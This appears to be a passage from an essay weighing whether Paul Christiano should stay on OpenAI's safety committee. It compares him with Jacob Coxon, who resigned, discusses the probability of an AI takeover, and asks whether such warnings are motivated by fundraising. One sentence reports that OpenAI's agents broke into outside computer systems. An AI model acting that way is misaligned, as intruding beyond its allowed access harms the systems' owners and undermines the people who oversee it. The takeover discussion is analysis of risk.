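High stakes strengthen the arguments for Christiano staying on the committee and for leaving it by the same amount. Suppose a takeover would kill half of humanity, and his work on the committee lowered the three-year risk of one from 15% to 14.9%. He would save about four million lives on average, which would easily justify any damage to his reputation. But if his presence instead made people more relaxed about OpenAI and raised the risk to 15.1%, staying would lead to about four million more deaths on average. The decision therefore depends on whether his influence reduces the risk more than his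 presence raises it by making OpenAI look responsible, and nobody can measure either effect at present.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, chose to leave. He resigned on September 8, the day before the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment.

Coxon had spent a few years at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models, and moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within a few months he concluded that no company could develop AI safely. In a PBS discussion carried by the Minnesota station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said Coxon was not criticizing Anthropic in particular. Coxon thought competition between companies and the race with China made it impossible for the private sector to be careful enough, so the government had to get involved. He put the chance that AI could end humanity at roughly 10%.

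Coxon's resignation got a lot of attention. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague had publicly agreed with him. TechCrunch, as reprinted by Ammon News, wrote that he had quit to call attention to irresponsible development and that "it seems to have worked". About a week later he explained his concerns on national television, in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). Two months after that, Gibbs still mentioned him in the report on Christiano's lecture.

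It is much harder to tell whether Christiano changed anything at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called for AI development to slow down that month, but he had already signed the employees' letter on pacing in July, so he was probably moving toward that position anyway.

Coxon and Christiano made opposite choices, though they roughly agree about the danger. Coxon's 10% is a little lower than the 15% chance Christiano gave of losing control within three years, but Coxon was talking about the end of humanity, a worse outcome. They disagree more about what a company can achieve. Christiano also thinks that bringing the risk down to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but he believes a developer can do a lot of good before governments act. If Coxon is right that competition keeps every company from acting on its good intentions, Christiano can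 do little good from his board seat.

Their jobs also differed. A researcher who helps a company build frontier models speeds up what he fears, so quitting at least withdraws his own labor. Christiano's job is to oversee the work, and if he quit, OpenAI would lose a critic. Coxon's decision is therefore a weak precedent for him. It would be a stronger one if the committee turned out to have no real influence, because Christiano would then mainly be contributing his reputation to OpenAI.

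Coxon showed that a resignation can produce a clear message, since nobody asked why he was still building AI. Three of the articles about Christiano's warnings were partly about why he was giving them while serving on the board. But a person can resign from a company only once. Christiano attracted coverage when he joined in September, when he gave his lectures and when he appeared on the podcast, and he can still resign later. If he did, he would probably keep most of the press's interest, since a former role at OpenAI was enough for Fortune to cover him in 2023.

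For now, staying on the board seems the better choice for Christiano. He has had the seat for less than three months, and he has used the attention it brings to say things that OpenAI's managers must have disliked. The case for staying will weaken if OpenAI keeps releasing more dangerous models and he has no visible effect. He could answer Dellinger's question about the lever by publishing the conditions under which he would leave. These might include OpenAI releasing a model the committee had halted, or managers withholding test results from the committee. Publishing them would reveal nothing confidential and would make it harder for him to keep putting off a decision.

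### Whether alarm is good for fundraising

Dellinger also pointed out that some of the researchers giving the warnings work for nonprofits that need to raise money, and that "urgency can be a great fundraiser", but thought it might be too cynical to look only at this motive. The point applies to Christiano, who runs ARC, and to Shlegeris and Lifland. Someone who gives money to prevent an AI takeover will probably give more if it might happen next year than if it might happen in 2060.

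Christiano's reputation as a relative optimist within the field is better evidence against the suggestion that he used fear to raise money than his long record of warnings. He was already running ARC, a nonprofit, when Fortune reported his views in 2023, so the record alone does not answer the suggestion. In the discussion under his *Personal statement*, one LessWrong user who had followed the subject since about 2010 remembered two leading thinkers: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the pessimist, and Christiano, who argued that alignment was relatively tractable and that people had a reasonable chance of aligning AI systems built with ordinary methods. Others doubted that Christiano had played this optimistic role in public, but one agreed that he had probably played it within the AI safety community, where a nonprofit like ARC would look for many of its donors.

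In August, Christiano told readers that ARC had only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, an unusual admission for someone raising money. He had also spent the previous two years in a government job, where his salary did not depend on donations.

The objection also partly reverses cause and effect. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely than others to start or join a nonprofit that tries to prevent it, so their jobs would match their beliefs even if money had no influence on what they thought. Cancer researchers also need grants, and few people treat that as a reason to doubt that cancer is dangerous.

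People who work for AI companies face a similar suspicion, although they raise money from investors instead of donors. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the industry's leaders of misleading the public with catastrophic warnings about their own technology. Critics often suspect that such warnings are a kind of advertising, because calling a product dangerous enough to destroy the world also makes it sound impressive. 24 Kanal suggested another motive, that companies talk about the danger first so that nobody will suspect them of causing it.

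If nonprofits warn to get donations and companies warn to get investment, then nearly everyone who knows enough to warn has a suspect motive. They would have the same motives whether or not the danger was real, so the motives are not evidence that the warnings are false. The objection is most useful as a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the speaker. Christiano's case partly rests on such evidence, because anyone can read about the mathematics results and the incidents at OpenAI. But his probabilities are personal judgments, and a hidden bias would do the most damage there.

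### Replies from OpenAI and others

Some of the fullest responses came from writers. Wells's article begins, "It's hard to believe I'm writing this." Wells had been reading about the risks of AI only "distractedly", and wrote that the events in Toronto made the risks feel more real and urgent. Mowshowitz, who already shared many of Christiano's worries, usually adds a lot of commentary to podcasts, but this time he told readers that what Christiano said mattered more than his own remarks and that they should consider listening to the whole interview.

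OpenAI and Altman do not seem to have replied publicly to the November warnings. Gibbs, Dellinger and Wilkins quote no reply from the company, Kolter, any other director, or any official or legislator, and none of them mentions asking for one.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems, TechCrunch asked the company what Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, thought of its approach to safety. According to Syzov's version of the report, OpenAI did not answer, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. Some politicians were already paying attention to the wider danger by then. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement* mentioned that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

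About a month before the Toronto lectures, Altman said that AI's benefits justified accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. The article also reported that he and Anthropic still differed over regulation. Christiano could agree about accepting some harm, since societies do so with cars and medicines. But people can recall a dangerous car or withdraw a drug, whereas after a takeover they would have lost the power to correct their mistake. Altman's willingness to accept "some harm" therefore does not show how large a risk of takeover he would accept.
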